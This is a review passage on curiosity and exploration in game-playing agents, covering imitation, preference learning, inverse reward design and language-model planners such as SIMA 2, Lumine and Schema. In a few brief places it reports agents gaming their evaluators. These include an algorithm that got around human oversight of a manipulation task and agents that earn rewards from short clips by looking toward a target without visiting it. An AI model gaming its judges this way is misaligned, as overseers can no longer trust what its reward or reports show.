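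In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) found a way to get variety without a curiosity reward. They wanted to find unfair ways of beating the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. An ordinary agent, rewarded mainly for scoring, found only two methods in 20 training runs, and a developer would have had to fix both before the agent found a third.

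The group solved this by training agents one after another and giving each new agent no reward for repeating an earlier method. A shot counted as a repeat if it was the same type as an earlier shot and was taken within two metres of where that one was taken. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer and found ten methods, including the original two. When the group first showed its results to the development team, six of the methods matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of play. The agents were playing an outdated version of the game that still had those exploits.

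Each of these hockey agents concentrated on scoring. None was curious, and the variety came from the series as a whole. The method depended on a person who knew that shot type and position were the differences that mattered. A studio could explore the invented map in the same way, with each new agent looking for the fastest route that differs from all the earlier ones. Together the agents would probably discover a lot about the map without any of them stopping at the tower, unless it offered a shortcut.

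### Novelty and human interest

A novelty bonus fades with familiarity, as human interest does. A player who has climbed a tower five times is unlikely to want to climb it again for the view.

But the timing depends on when the program clears its memory. If the program never clears its memory during training, the tower's bonus eventually becomes negligible. With a step penalty, the agent then learns to go straight to the gate, so it no longer shows curiosity once training is finished. If the program clears its memory after every episode, as the Pokémon and GameBoyWorlds programs did, the agent can earn the full bonus for climbing the same tower in every episode. A person does something in between, remembering the tower from last week but perhaps wanting to see it again.

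Boredom within an episode also requires some memory. The network usually stops changing after training, so the agent can avoid places it has already seen only if its input identifies them. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a small map that marked the coordinates it had visited.

Their figures make it hard to compare such an agent with a person, because the agents had much more time. Over thirty playthroughs, skilled players covered about 2,000 coordinates on average and finished in about 17,000 steps. The agents covered more than 4,000 coordinates but had about 116,000 steps. With that much time, a person might have seen far more of the map, or might have stopped looking.

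People also lose interest in whole categories, as some players in Shinobi Valley may have done with its caves. A reward based on visit counts would treat the next cave as entirely new. One based on prediction error might do a little better, because a network trained on two empty caves may accurately predict the inside of a third.

The larger difference is that a novelty bonus doesn't depend on what a place means. A player who sees a ruined tower may think that somebody once lived there, that something happened to them and that they may have left something behind. A program that compares screens detects only an unusual arrangement of grey pixels, and it might give a larger bonus for an oddly colored rock. Whidden's repair could also make an agent overlook the clue in Breath of the Wild where one of three matching trees has an extra apple. The apple changes very little of the screen, but a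 player who notices it may spend several minutes working out what it is for.

The correlations in the Crafter and Atari studies don't establish whether people actually seek novelty or control. Gruaz and colleagues add that different experiments have fitted human behavior with different curiosity rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. They suggest that people may use whichever reward suits the task. If so, no single formula will make an agent curious in the way a person is.

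Some of the human evidence looks like a response to prediction error. Gruaz and colleagues cite experiments in which babies preferred a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, and adults risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked. But these surprises depend on knowing how walls and cards normally behave, and the pixels of a car passing through a wall may be no harder to predict than those of a car that stops.

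An agent that recognized objects and knew how they normally behave might therefore be surprised by more of the things that surprise people. Dharna and colleagues note that recognizing flowers as flowers would have kept Whidden's agent from watching them, but they warn that the same problem might just recur at a higher level of abstraction. For example, in a game that generates ruins at random, an agent rewarded for finding unfamiliar ruins might never reach the gate.

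## Learning from players what they value

A designer who can't say what makes a ruined tower worth climbing can instead collect evidence from people, such as recordings of how they play, their choices between clips, or a reward that someone wrote for another level.

### Copying recorded play

Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, needs no reward. The data are recordings of people playing, cut into pairs of a screen o and the action a that the player took next. A network π learns to give the recorded actions a high probability by minimizing

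L = −Σ log π(a | o)

over all the pairs. The finished agent looks at a screen, computes a probability for each action and picks one at random in those proportions. If 40% of the recorded players turned off the road at the tower, a well-trained clone will turn off about 40% of the time. An agent that always took the likeliest action would stay on the road every time, even if it had learned the players' habits perfectly.

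Recent behavior-cloning agents have learned from thousands of hours of play. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used more than 8,300 hours from a range of 3D games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used 40,000 hours of online video from over 1,000 games, choosing videos in which the players displayed their controller inputs on screen.

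A clone learns what players did but not why. Suppose the recorded players climbed towers because the towers held treasure. On a level where the treasure is in caves, the clone would still climb the towers and might walk past the caves.

The clone might not even have connected the detour with the tower. Imitation can lead to "causal confusion", in which a network predicts an action from something that merely accompanies it. In an example that Yue and colleagues repeat, a driving agent learns to brake when it sees its own brake light, because braking and the light nearly always occur together. If a signpost stood below every tower in the recordings, a clone might learn to turn off at signposts. Yue and colleagues found that larger networks with more data generally relied more on the screen and less on their own previous actions. This wouldn't rule out the signpost error, because the signpost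 is on the screen too.

Clones also tend to miss brief actions that look optional. In a maze in the shooting game Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and Yue and colleagues' agent often failed to press them all. They explain that skipping a button differs only subtly from the recorded play. Giving the agent the written instruction "press the red button" raised its success rate substantially, though they ran each condition only five times. Turning off towards a tower also takes only a moment, so a clone could match nearly all of a player's actions and still never visit it.

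### What the recordings leave out

Cleaning the data can remove some detours before training starts. Yue and colleagues told players to leave waiting periods out of their recordings. Magne and colleagues began with 71,000 hours of video and discarded every segment in which the player used the controls in less than half of the timesteps, because an agent trained on everything did nothing too often. This filter would remove a minute that a player spent standing on the tower without touching the controls. The videos also came from a particular group, 818 creators who showed their inputs on screen, a habit that began with speedrunners but has since spread to casual players.

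Magne and colleagues gave their agent only the current frame because earlier frames did not help in their tests. The agent therefore has no record of whether it has already climbed the tower.

Schneider, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the agents in *ASH* a longer memory. The agents learned Pokémon Emerald and The Legend of Zelda: The Minish Cap from internet videos that don't show the players' inputs, so a second network, trained on the agents' own play, inferred the button presses. The program looks for key moments, which are scenes that recur in several videos, and stores each one an agent reaches. If an agent goes too long without reaching a new one, the program finds videos that resemble its situation and trains on them. Over eight hours, the agents reached an average of 11.2 out of 12 milestones in Pokémon and 9.9 out of 12 in Zelda. The strongest alternative averaged 9.3 and 7.8.

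Under this rule, a tower that many players climb can become a key moment, and visiting it then counts as progress. A place that only one curious player found can't become a key moment.

### Choosing between clips

In preference learning, people compare clips of play and say which they prefer. A network r̂ learns to give each clip a score, usually on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(A) − r̂(B)))

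Under the Bradley–Terry model, two clips with equal scores should each be chosen half of the time. If people choose a clip of the tower route over a clip of the direct route 70% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An agent then trains by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward.

In preference learning, the tower route gets the higher score because a majority preferred it, so the optimal policy takes it every time rather than 70% of the time. Imitation would preserve the proportions.

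Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, combined the two methods in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game. Players start at one of four points on an island and run to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto the main map. People use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular one, about ten seconds away. They borrowed their procedure from the training of language models:

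1. They trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, with only the screen as input. It reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts.
2. They trained it further on 300 recordings of successful runs, 100 for each pad. It then reached a pad 89% of the time.
3. They recorded 2,400 runs by this agent. A program ranked runs to the preferred pad above runs to another pad, and those above runs that reached none. Within each class, it ranked shorter runs higher.
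4. They trained a reward model on comparisons between 1,000 of the runs and tested it on the other 1,400. About 100 comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy, which they estimate would take a person less than an hour.
5. The agent practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, with the model's score as its reward.

The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently, but when the right pad was the target, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. The agent from step 2 had hardly ever gone there from the right-hand starting points, so it rarely earned a reward to learn from. The researchers solved this by having it imitate the best-scoring fifth of the runs before step 5, and the final agents reached either pad nearly every time.

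This agent had no step penalty, but the ranking in step 3 still favored short runs. The agent from step 1 had taken some indirect routes, like the people it copied, and the 300 examples in step 2 had already made it more direct. This suited the purpose, but a designer who wanted to keep the players' detours would have lost them. Because a program supplied the preferences, the experiment shows that an agent can learn a preference from comparisons, but not what people would have preferred.

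A reward model can also learn the wrong preference. One version processed the images with random weights instead of the trained network. When the right-hand pad was the target, its accuracy fell to about 20% with more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favor short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began.

A learned preference can supplement a speed reward instead of replacing it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds to the ordinary reward a prediction of what people would like, multiplied by a weight λ. On the invented map, the detour to the tower adds 0.20 in step penalties. If the detour also earns 0.85 in predicted human reward, the agent climbs the tower whenever λ is above about 0.24. The designer no longer has to set a bonus for the tower but still has to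 choose λ.

### Rewarding what looks right

Judges can reward only what a clip shows, so if clips last a few seconds, an agent might earn most of the reward for curiosity by turning towards the tower, pausing and walking on. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which an algorithm got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Jelley and colleagues call this kind of exploitation a common failure, and suggest either keeping the agent close to its original policy or retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the unwanted behavior.

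The judges' instructions matter too. Yue and colleagues had people count faults in clips of their agents. The faults included standing idle, moving backwards and repeating loops, so an agent that stopped to look at the scenery would have done badly.

A companion character may only need to look convincing. Milani and colleagues wanted convincing characters but did not want to deceive players about who controlled them, and their judges mostly noticed smooth movement. A studio that wants to predict how many players will find the tower also needs agents that leave the route where players do.

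### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of play, as imitation does, but looks for a reward that would explain what the players did. In a common version, the researcher lists things that players might care about and fits a weight to each. An agent can then train on the fitted reward in a level that nobody has played. For example, if players climbed towers and the fitted weight on high viewpoints is large, the agent should climb a lighthouse too, whereas an agent that only imitates the recordings might ignore it because it has seen only towers.

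Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, applied this to World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. Their data gave the locations of more than 70,000 players' characters every ten minutes over three years. They defined five motives: advancement, competition, relationships, teamwork and escapism. For each motive i, a network estimated Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward of that kind a player could expect after choosing zone a in situation s. The researchers then looked for weights φᵢ, adding up to 1, under which each player's actual choice was at least as good as every alternative a′:

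Σ φᵢQᵢ(s, a) ≥ Σ φᵢQᵢ(s, a′)

No set of weights satisfies this for every choice, so the program minimized the total shortfall. The sum is also an approximation, because each Qᵢ is calculated as if the player will pursue only motive i from then on.

Across all players, advancement had a weight of 0.40, relationships 0.21, teamwork 0.16, escapism 0.12 and competition 0.10. A model with these weights predicted the next zone correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a model in which players cared only about advancement and 31.0% for a simple classifier that imitated their choices.

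Curiosity is missing from the list. The group took its motives from survey research that includes "discovery", but it used only five that it could often observe in the data. If a player travelled somewhere just to see it, the method had to attribute the trip to another motive or treat it as a mistake.

The weights may reflect opportunities as well as tastes. The weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Before that, players with a level 70 character couldn't advance it however much they wanted to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble distinguishing intention from poor play. Some players spent hundreds of hours on solo quests without levelling up quickly, perhaps because they enjoyed the quests or didn't know a faster way to level up.

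### One visit, several explanations

The same problem arises if somebody climbs the tower on the invented map once. Lin writes that a style of decision-making encodes both what an agent values and how it estimates success. The visit could come from a liking for views, the hope of finding an item, or a mistaken belief that the gate is that way. A reward can be found to fit each story, and the recording alone can't decide between them. Further observations could:

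| Observation | Likes the view | Hopes for an item | Is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player already knows that the tower is empty | Still climbs | Stays on the road | May still climb |
| The screen shows the way to the gate | Still climbs | Still climbs | Stays on the road |
| The player reaches the top | Stands and looks out | Searches the floor and corners | Looks for the road or turns back |
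| The player returns to the level a week later | May climb again | Skips a tower already searched | Remembers the way |

Suppose the three explanations are equally likely at first, and that a player would climb with probability 0.8 for the view, 0.8 for an item and 0.4 if lost. After one climb, the probabilities of the explanations are 40%, 40% and 20%. The player then learns that the tower is empty and climbs again. If a player looking for an item would now climb with a probability of only 0.1, the probability that the player climbs for the view rises to about 73%. If the player climbs a third time with the route to the gate on screen, when a lost player would climb with a probability of only 0.05, the probability of the view explanation rises to about 97%. These figures are invented, but they show how two well-chosen tests can help distinguish explanations that fit a single recording equally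 well.

A player who climbed the tower just to see what was at the top would also lose interest on learning that it was empty. To tell whether a player is curious or hoping to find an item, the designer could put something strange but obviously useless at the top.

Even if a player certainly likes the view, a 20-step detour shows only that the view is worth at least 20 steps to them. The designer could find out how much more it is worth by moving the tower further from the road. If the player still makes a detour of 40 steps but not one of 80, the view is worth between 40 and 80 steps.

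### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer's written reward is also a piece of behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what its author wanted in the situations the author had in mind. Their method needs the written reward w̃, the training level M̃ for which the author chose it, and a set of candidates for the true reward. Each reward is a list of weights on features, such as steps taken or grass crossed. The method assumes that authors tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior, by their own true standard, on the training level:

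P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here w is a candidate, ξ is a route the agent would take under the written reward, and φ(ξ) is the route's feature totals. A higher β means more trust in the author's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate, and the agent plans with a sample of the candidates.

The group tested this on a grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and had considered only maps of dirt and grass when writing the reward. The test maps also contained lava, which the reward didn't cover, so a robot that took the reward literally could drive straight into it. Under inverse reward design, the robot treated the weight on lava as unknown, because any value would have produced the same behavior on the training map. It planned for the worst candidate value and went around the lava. This worked reliably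 when the robot had a feature that identified lava, and much less well when it relied on a classifier trained only on the other terrains.

Suppose somebody wrote the reward for the invented map (−0.01 per step and 1 at the gate) with only roads and empty fields in mind. On such levels, the agent takes the shortest road whether the weight on visiting a tower is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and whether the step penalty is 0.01 or 0.0001. The written reward is therefore almost no evidence of how many steps a tower visit is worth. If the designer had considered levels with towers and still left them out of the reward, that would suggest a visit was worth less than 0.20.

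*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward may not be one the designer could have chosen. For example, the designer may have liked towers but had no way for the program to detect them.

An agent that is unsure how much the tower is worth may still skip it. If the tower's weight is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the tower route returns either 0.20 or 0.70, an average of 0.45, while the direct route returns 0.40. An agent that maximizes the average visits the tower. One that plans for the worst case, as the Lavaland robot did, compares 0.20 with 0.40 and takes the direct route.

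If −0.5 is also a candidate, the cautious agent avoids the tower even when the shortest road runs through its courtyard, walking up to 49 extra steps to get around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, "like a giant pot of gold". In a level full of new attractions, such an agent could explore even less than one that took the speed reward literally.

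They suggest that the agent should ask the author follow-up questions. For example, the author could easily say whether the tower is worth 20 steps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that infers a single true reward from separate rewards the author writes for several levels. An author could write a plain speed reward for an empty field and add a bonus on a level with a tower. The second reward would then provide evidence about the tower's value that is missing from the first.

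### Whose preferences count

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning depend on whoever made the recordings, preference learning on the judges, and inverse reward design on whoever wrote the reward. These people may not be the ones who will play the game.

Pooling people's choices can also hide disagreements. If 70% of the choices favor the tower clip, everyone may be slightly undecided, or 30% of people may always prefer the road. The fitted score is the same in both cases, but in the second case the agent would always do what that 30% dislikes.

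One solution is to fit a reward to each person. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) does this for professional esports players, whereas earlier work in sports fitted one reward to a whole league. For each professional, a network learns to distinguish that player's style from other play, and its score shows how closely a recruit matches that style. This is practical for professionals with many recorded matches, but less so for a new player.

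Another is to let players choose. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents at Sony for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. The reward is

r = r_task + Σ θᵢrᵢ

where each rᵢ rewards a style, such as saving tires or fighting with a particular weapon, and θᵢ is its weight. The network receives the weights as part of its input and trains over a range of values, so a user can change them afterwards without retraining it. A driver who saves tires loses some speed, and the user decides how much to give up. On the invented map, a player could set the weight on the tower to 0.1 for a companion that heads straight for the gate, or to 0.3 for one that climbs first.

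However, the researchers wrote the style rewards by hand, so users can choose only among styles they anticipated. *UBCL* (2025) notes that the reward weights in earlier adjustable agents were not tied to data on human behavior, which made it hard to reproduce a particular person's style. It also finds that rewards learned from players are hard to control afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle estimate a player's weights as starting settings for the player to correct. But after a single visit to a tower, the estimate would be little better than a guess, and asking the player would be easier.

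## Combining reasoning about objectives with low-level control

A player could tell a companion character that a ruined tower is worth a visit, but a network that only turns images into key presses can't use that advice. Some newer agents can, because a high-level planner decides what to pursue next and states it as a subgoal, such as "go to the top of the tower", and a low-level controller turns the subgoal into movements.

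### Speed on each leg

Suppose the road on the invented map passes closest to the tower after 30 steps, and the top of the tower is ten steps off the road. If the planner picks the tower first and the gate second, the controller walks two legs of 40 steps each. Suppose also that the controller was trained with a reward of 1 for reaching whatever subgoal it received and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. It then earns 0.60 for each leg, and would earn less by a slower route. This gives it good reason to hurry but doesn't discourage it from going to the tower, because the planner is the one that compares the tower with the gate.

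The planner needs its own standard for comparing routes. If it added up the controller's rewards, the two legs would be worth 1.20 and the direct run 0.40, so it would add stops wherever it could. With the step penalty and the 0.25 bonus from the earlier example, the tower route is worth 0.45 and the direct run 0.40, so the planner chooses the tower route, as a single network would.

Splitting the agent into a planner and a controller therefore doesn't change which route is best under a given reward, but it makes the agent's decision easier to change. If a designer alters the tower's value or a player gives an instruction in words, the planner can take account of it at its next choice. The controller needs no retraining because it can already walk to a tower.

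Speed can still be the wrong objective within a leg. A player might want to stroll, or to stop at a mural beside the path, but a controller trained for speed will hurry past the mural unless the planner detects it in time and changes the subgoal. If the mural is in view for 8 steps and the planner checks the scene every 25, it will detect the mural only about a third of the time.

### One pass through the loop

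Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 steps, and the last five steps to the top of the tower are stairs. One pass might go as follows:

1. The planner receives an image of the road and the tower, with a note that 100 steps remain.
2. It lists candidate aims, such as going straight to the gate, climbing the tower or following a wall on the right.
3. It chooses the tower, because the agent could make the visit and still reach the gate at step 80.
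4. It gives the controller the subgoal "go to the top of the tower".
5. The controller walks 30 steps along the road and five more to the foot of the tower, where rubble blocks the stairs.
6. It stops and reports that it is stuck, with a new image.
7. The planner revises its choice. The gate is 35 steps away and 65 steps remain, so the agent can spend up to 30 steps looking for another way up.

Without the last two stages, the controller might push against the rubble until time ran out.

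### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised this arrangement in 1999, long before language models could plan. They defined an "option" as a course of action with three parts: the states in which an agent can start it, the policy it then follows, and a rule for when it ends. "Climb the tower" could be an option that starts anywhere on the road and ends at the top. An agent that uses options chooses among whole courses of action as well as single steps, which is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning.

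The value of starting option o in state s is

Q(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_k + γᵏV(s′)]

where k is the number of steps the option takes, s′ is the state in which it ends, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. With a step penalty of 0.01, no discounting and no bonus at the tower, climbing costs 0.40, and the gate is then worth 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The tower option is therefore worth 0.20 and the option of walking to the gate 0.40. Giving the agent an option to climb the tower doesn't give it a reason to do so.

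Options help more with exploration during training. If an agent picks one of four directions at random at every step, its chance of following a particular 40-step route to the tower is about 1 in 10²⁴. If it picks at random between a tower option and a gate option, it heads for the tower half the time. An agent with options will therefore find out sooner whether there is a reward at the tower.

The options can come from hand-written rules or from training. The language model in the Electronic Arts shooting game described earlier worked in much the same way, choosing among trained skills.

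### A classical planner over a neural controller

Choosing subgoals can also help an agent cross a large map. The neural agent that Ubisoft tested in Hyper Scape reached its goal less often as the maps grew. *Large-scale Automatic Learning of Autonomous Agent Behavior with Structured Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beeching, 2022) describes work from a four-month internship at Ubisoft that aimed to improve long-distance navigation on maps 1 km by 1 km by combining a neural controller with a classical planning algorithm.

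In this kind of system, a graph of points covers the map. The planner searches the graph for a short path, much as navigation-mesh software does, and the controller only has to get from one point to the next. Beeching placed the points at random, with and without a distance constraint. In separate work on scanned buildings, Beeching trained a network to approximate a classical path planner when the connections between points were uncertain.

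This kind of planner chooses intermediate points but not the destination. On the invented map, it might divide the road into four legs of 15 steps, and both the planner and the controller would favor the short route. Someone would still have to set the tower as a destination.

### A large model that instructs a small one

A language model can also suggest the destination. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. The team built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast version of Google's language model that is less capable than the larger Gemini Pro. They trained the model on human play and on examples that combined play with written reasoning and dialogue, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

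SIMA 2 can do some planning itself. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. For harder tasks, the team added Gemini Pro as a separate planner. After a fixed number of steps, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. Gemini Pro also writes a summary to read at its next review, which helps it keep track of long tasks. In one demonstration, the pair followed a diagram to build a campfire, which meant collecting wood and stone and finding the right menu.

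Reasoning ability alone was not enough to play these games. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players on games it had trained on. The training also lowered its score on a mathematics test by about 15% and on a science test by about 20%, compared with the original Flash-Lite.

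SIMA 2 also explored instrumentally, when a task required it. Asked to find a campfire in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on, it looked around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, and went to check. Such exploration didn't always go well. In unfamiliar games, people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored poorly. A closer comparison is difficult because there were few human first attempts.

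### One network that stops to think

*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent that combines the planner and the controller in one network. It plays Genshin Impact, a role-playing game set in a large open world. The network receives a screen image five times a second. Each time, it either outputs actions immediately or first generates a short thought, which guides its actions until the next thought. Each set of actions contains a mouse movement and six successive combinations of keys, so the keys can change 30 times a second.

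ByteDance trained the network first to act, using 1,731 hours of human play, then to follow instructions, using 200 hours of labelled play, and finally to write thoughts, using 15 hours of annotated play. The thoughts cause little delay, with the first keys arriving after an average of 114 milliseconds without a thought and 234 milliseconds with one.

To test whether writing thoughts helped, ByteDance divided an opening story mission into five parts and ran each version of the agent three times on each part. The version that only followed instructions completed 10 of its 15 runs, and the version that wrote thoughts completed 14. The thinking version finished the whole mission in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 for new players and 53 for experts who had played it within the past week. It also completed the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, without training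 on it.

The thoughts helped by preventing detours. According to *Lumine*, the version without thoughts often got distracted by puzzles or enemies, lost track of the mission and wandered about, which a spectator might have taken for curiosity. The version with thoughts kept setting itself suitable goals and ignored the distractions, which was the right behavior because it had been instructed to complete the main story.

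The controller learned from human players who had to explore more than 80% of the region. ByteDance kept the stretches of play where they seemed to wander aimlessly, because these made the agent more robust. If the same planner had been instructed to see the sights, it might have led the agent to the puzzles.

### A planner that tests its own predictions

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which score agents on how few actions they need. A language model watches what its actions do and writes a program that simulates the game. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far and then picks a target. A search algorithm runs the program to find a sequence of actions that should reach the target, without making any moves in the real game.

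The system then carries out the sequence one action at a time, comparing each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it stops and returns control to the language model, which can correct the code or choose another target. A target can be the end of the level, an intermediate point or a situation that would reveal an unknown rule. The agent might therefore climb the tower on the invented map to find out whether its bell opens the gate, but not merely to explore it.

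With Claude Fable 5 as the language model, Schema scored 99.2%, compared with 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding tool. It finished all 25 games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 59.2% without the search and 52.4% without the step-by-step checks. In one level, the agent without the checks assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

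The three systems return to the planner at different times:

| System | What chooses the subgoal | When it chooses | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro | The larger model | At a fixed interval of steps | The smaller model, with a keyboard and mouse |
| Lumine | The network that also acts | When it writes a new thought, on average about every six seconds in the story mission | The same network, with up to 30 key changes a second |
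| Schema | A language model | When a plan ends or a prediction fails | A search algorithm that finds the moves |

Schema's rule saves effort in a turn-based puzzle game, but it could make an agent miss an attraction. If the simulation correctly predicts that a tower will appear beside the road, nothing interrupts the walk. A planner that looks at regular intervals could notice the tower even if it was predicted.

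An agent can also get through a long game without this kind of planner. Schneider and colleagues had their agents remember key moments from the game instead. They object that giving an agent its next sub-objective usually means a person has to lay out its path by hand. A language model can remove much of that work, but the person who writes the model's instructions still influences where the agent goes.

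### Turning a language model's judgement into a reward

A language model can also influence an agent during training by judging what is interesting or worthwhile. Martin Klissarov and colleagues did this for NetHack with Motif, a method published in 2023. They gave a language model pairs of the short messages that the game prints and had it choose the preferable message in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices, as is done with human preferences, and used its output to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent earned a higher game score than one trained directly on the score.

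This could help with a weakness of curiosity rewards, which may be as large for an unfamiliar corner of a field as for a tower. A language model would probably rank a message about discovering a ruined tower above one about more grass. But Motif's reward depended on the messages, so an agent would get no reward for finding a tower if the game displayed no message. Combining Motif's reward with other rewards could also cause problems. The NetHack agent described earlier, which hallucinated a false Oracle, came from this project and was trained on both Motif's reward and the reward for finding the Oracle.

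OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a language model to help choose what an agent practises. The program first estimates which tasks the agent is getting better at, so that it doesn't waste time on tasks that are too hard or already easy. But an agent can keep improving at endless small variations of the same task, so the language model picks out the tasks that people would probably find interesting, and the agent earns its reward by completing them. On the invented map, OMNI might choose "climb the tower" over "stand two steps further into the field". In both methods, the idea of what is interesting comes from a model trained on many people's writing, and a particular player may not share it.

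Google DeepMind used Gemini to propose tasks and to score SIMA 2's attempts. The scoring model rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as a success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with a small set of human preferences. In ASKA, SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded at all of them.

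Gemini's scores may overstate the improvement because they were also used to train the agent. But a separate test supports it. When people gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions, it got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The scoring brings back some of the pressure for speed. According to *SIMA 2*, the points depend partly on "directedness", which means not performing unnecessary actions. An agent told to reach the gate should therefore lose points if it visits the tower on the way, though the same visit would count as a success if the task were to climb the tower. The team told the model that proposes tasks to concentrate on skills that would advance the game, which made purely exploratory tasks less likely.

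### Thirty hours without an assigned task

In the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues at MIT, the language model chose the aims. Each of the 13 agents consisted of the coding assistant Claude Code and a simulated body with six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The agents received text descriptions of the island but no images.

These commands form a very simple controller. According to one agent, the move command makes the body walk in a straight line and stop at the first obstacle. The agents therefore had to work out routes themselves, and this agent recorded a ten-step procedure for climbing the Spire, the island's highest point. The agents also wrote programs that combined many commands, in effect building their own options from the six. One program built a Christmas tree out of blocks. It moved the body around the blocks already in place and retried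 when a command failed.

Many of their activities had no obvious use. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another cancelled its own juggling record after finding that the cube had hardly left its hands, and tried again under stricter rules. Two hours earlier, it had arranged 12 blocks as a clock and stood where the hour hand would be at four o'clock.

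The behavior most like visiting the ruined tower came from an agent that had left 25 blocks scattered across a plain. It called them an "accidental stone forest" and walked through them at the end of the hour, noting that they would disappear when the island reset. The walk did not help with any stated task, and the agent already had the position of every block.

The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything from the thirty hours. They gave each agent one of four goals and an hour on a fresh copy of the island, and compared it with agents that had no experience there. Both groups used the same underlying model, so the only difference was what the experienced agents had written in their memory files.

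| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 agents built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly without climbing | 3 of 13 agents failed | More than half failed |
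| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, though two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar heights; every tower was taller than 4 blocks |

Experience helped with three of the four goals. To find out why, Cloos and colleagues deleted particular pieces of knowledge from the files. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers, but an agent can create more by throwing the island's rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's memory, that agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed about the same.

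At least six agents also discovered that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher. The researchers hadn't known about this effect, which another AI model had added while writing the simulator's code.

Some agents had recorded false beliefs. One had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built taller towers. Another had recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as verified, and never reached a raised platform. A planner that remembers its conclusions can avoid repeating mistakes, but it can also stop testing actions that work.

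The agents didn't know the four goals while they were exploring, so exploration without an assigned purpose can evidently produce useful knowledge. The comparison doesn't show that this is the best way to gain such knowledge, because no group spent the thirty hours practising under instructions.

### How much the prompts explain

Describing the agents as curious and easily bored could have caused much of their behavior. To test this, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the description and with a much shorter system prompt (the model's standing instructions). They found no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a fixed list of activities can miss differences in how agents carry them out. Still, the description doesn't seem to have been necessary for varied behavior.

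It wasn't sufficient either. The researchers gave the same description to five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups did far less than the Claude agents. Only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran in different coding tools, so the cause could be the model, the tool or both.

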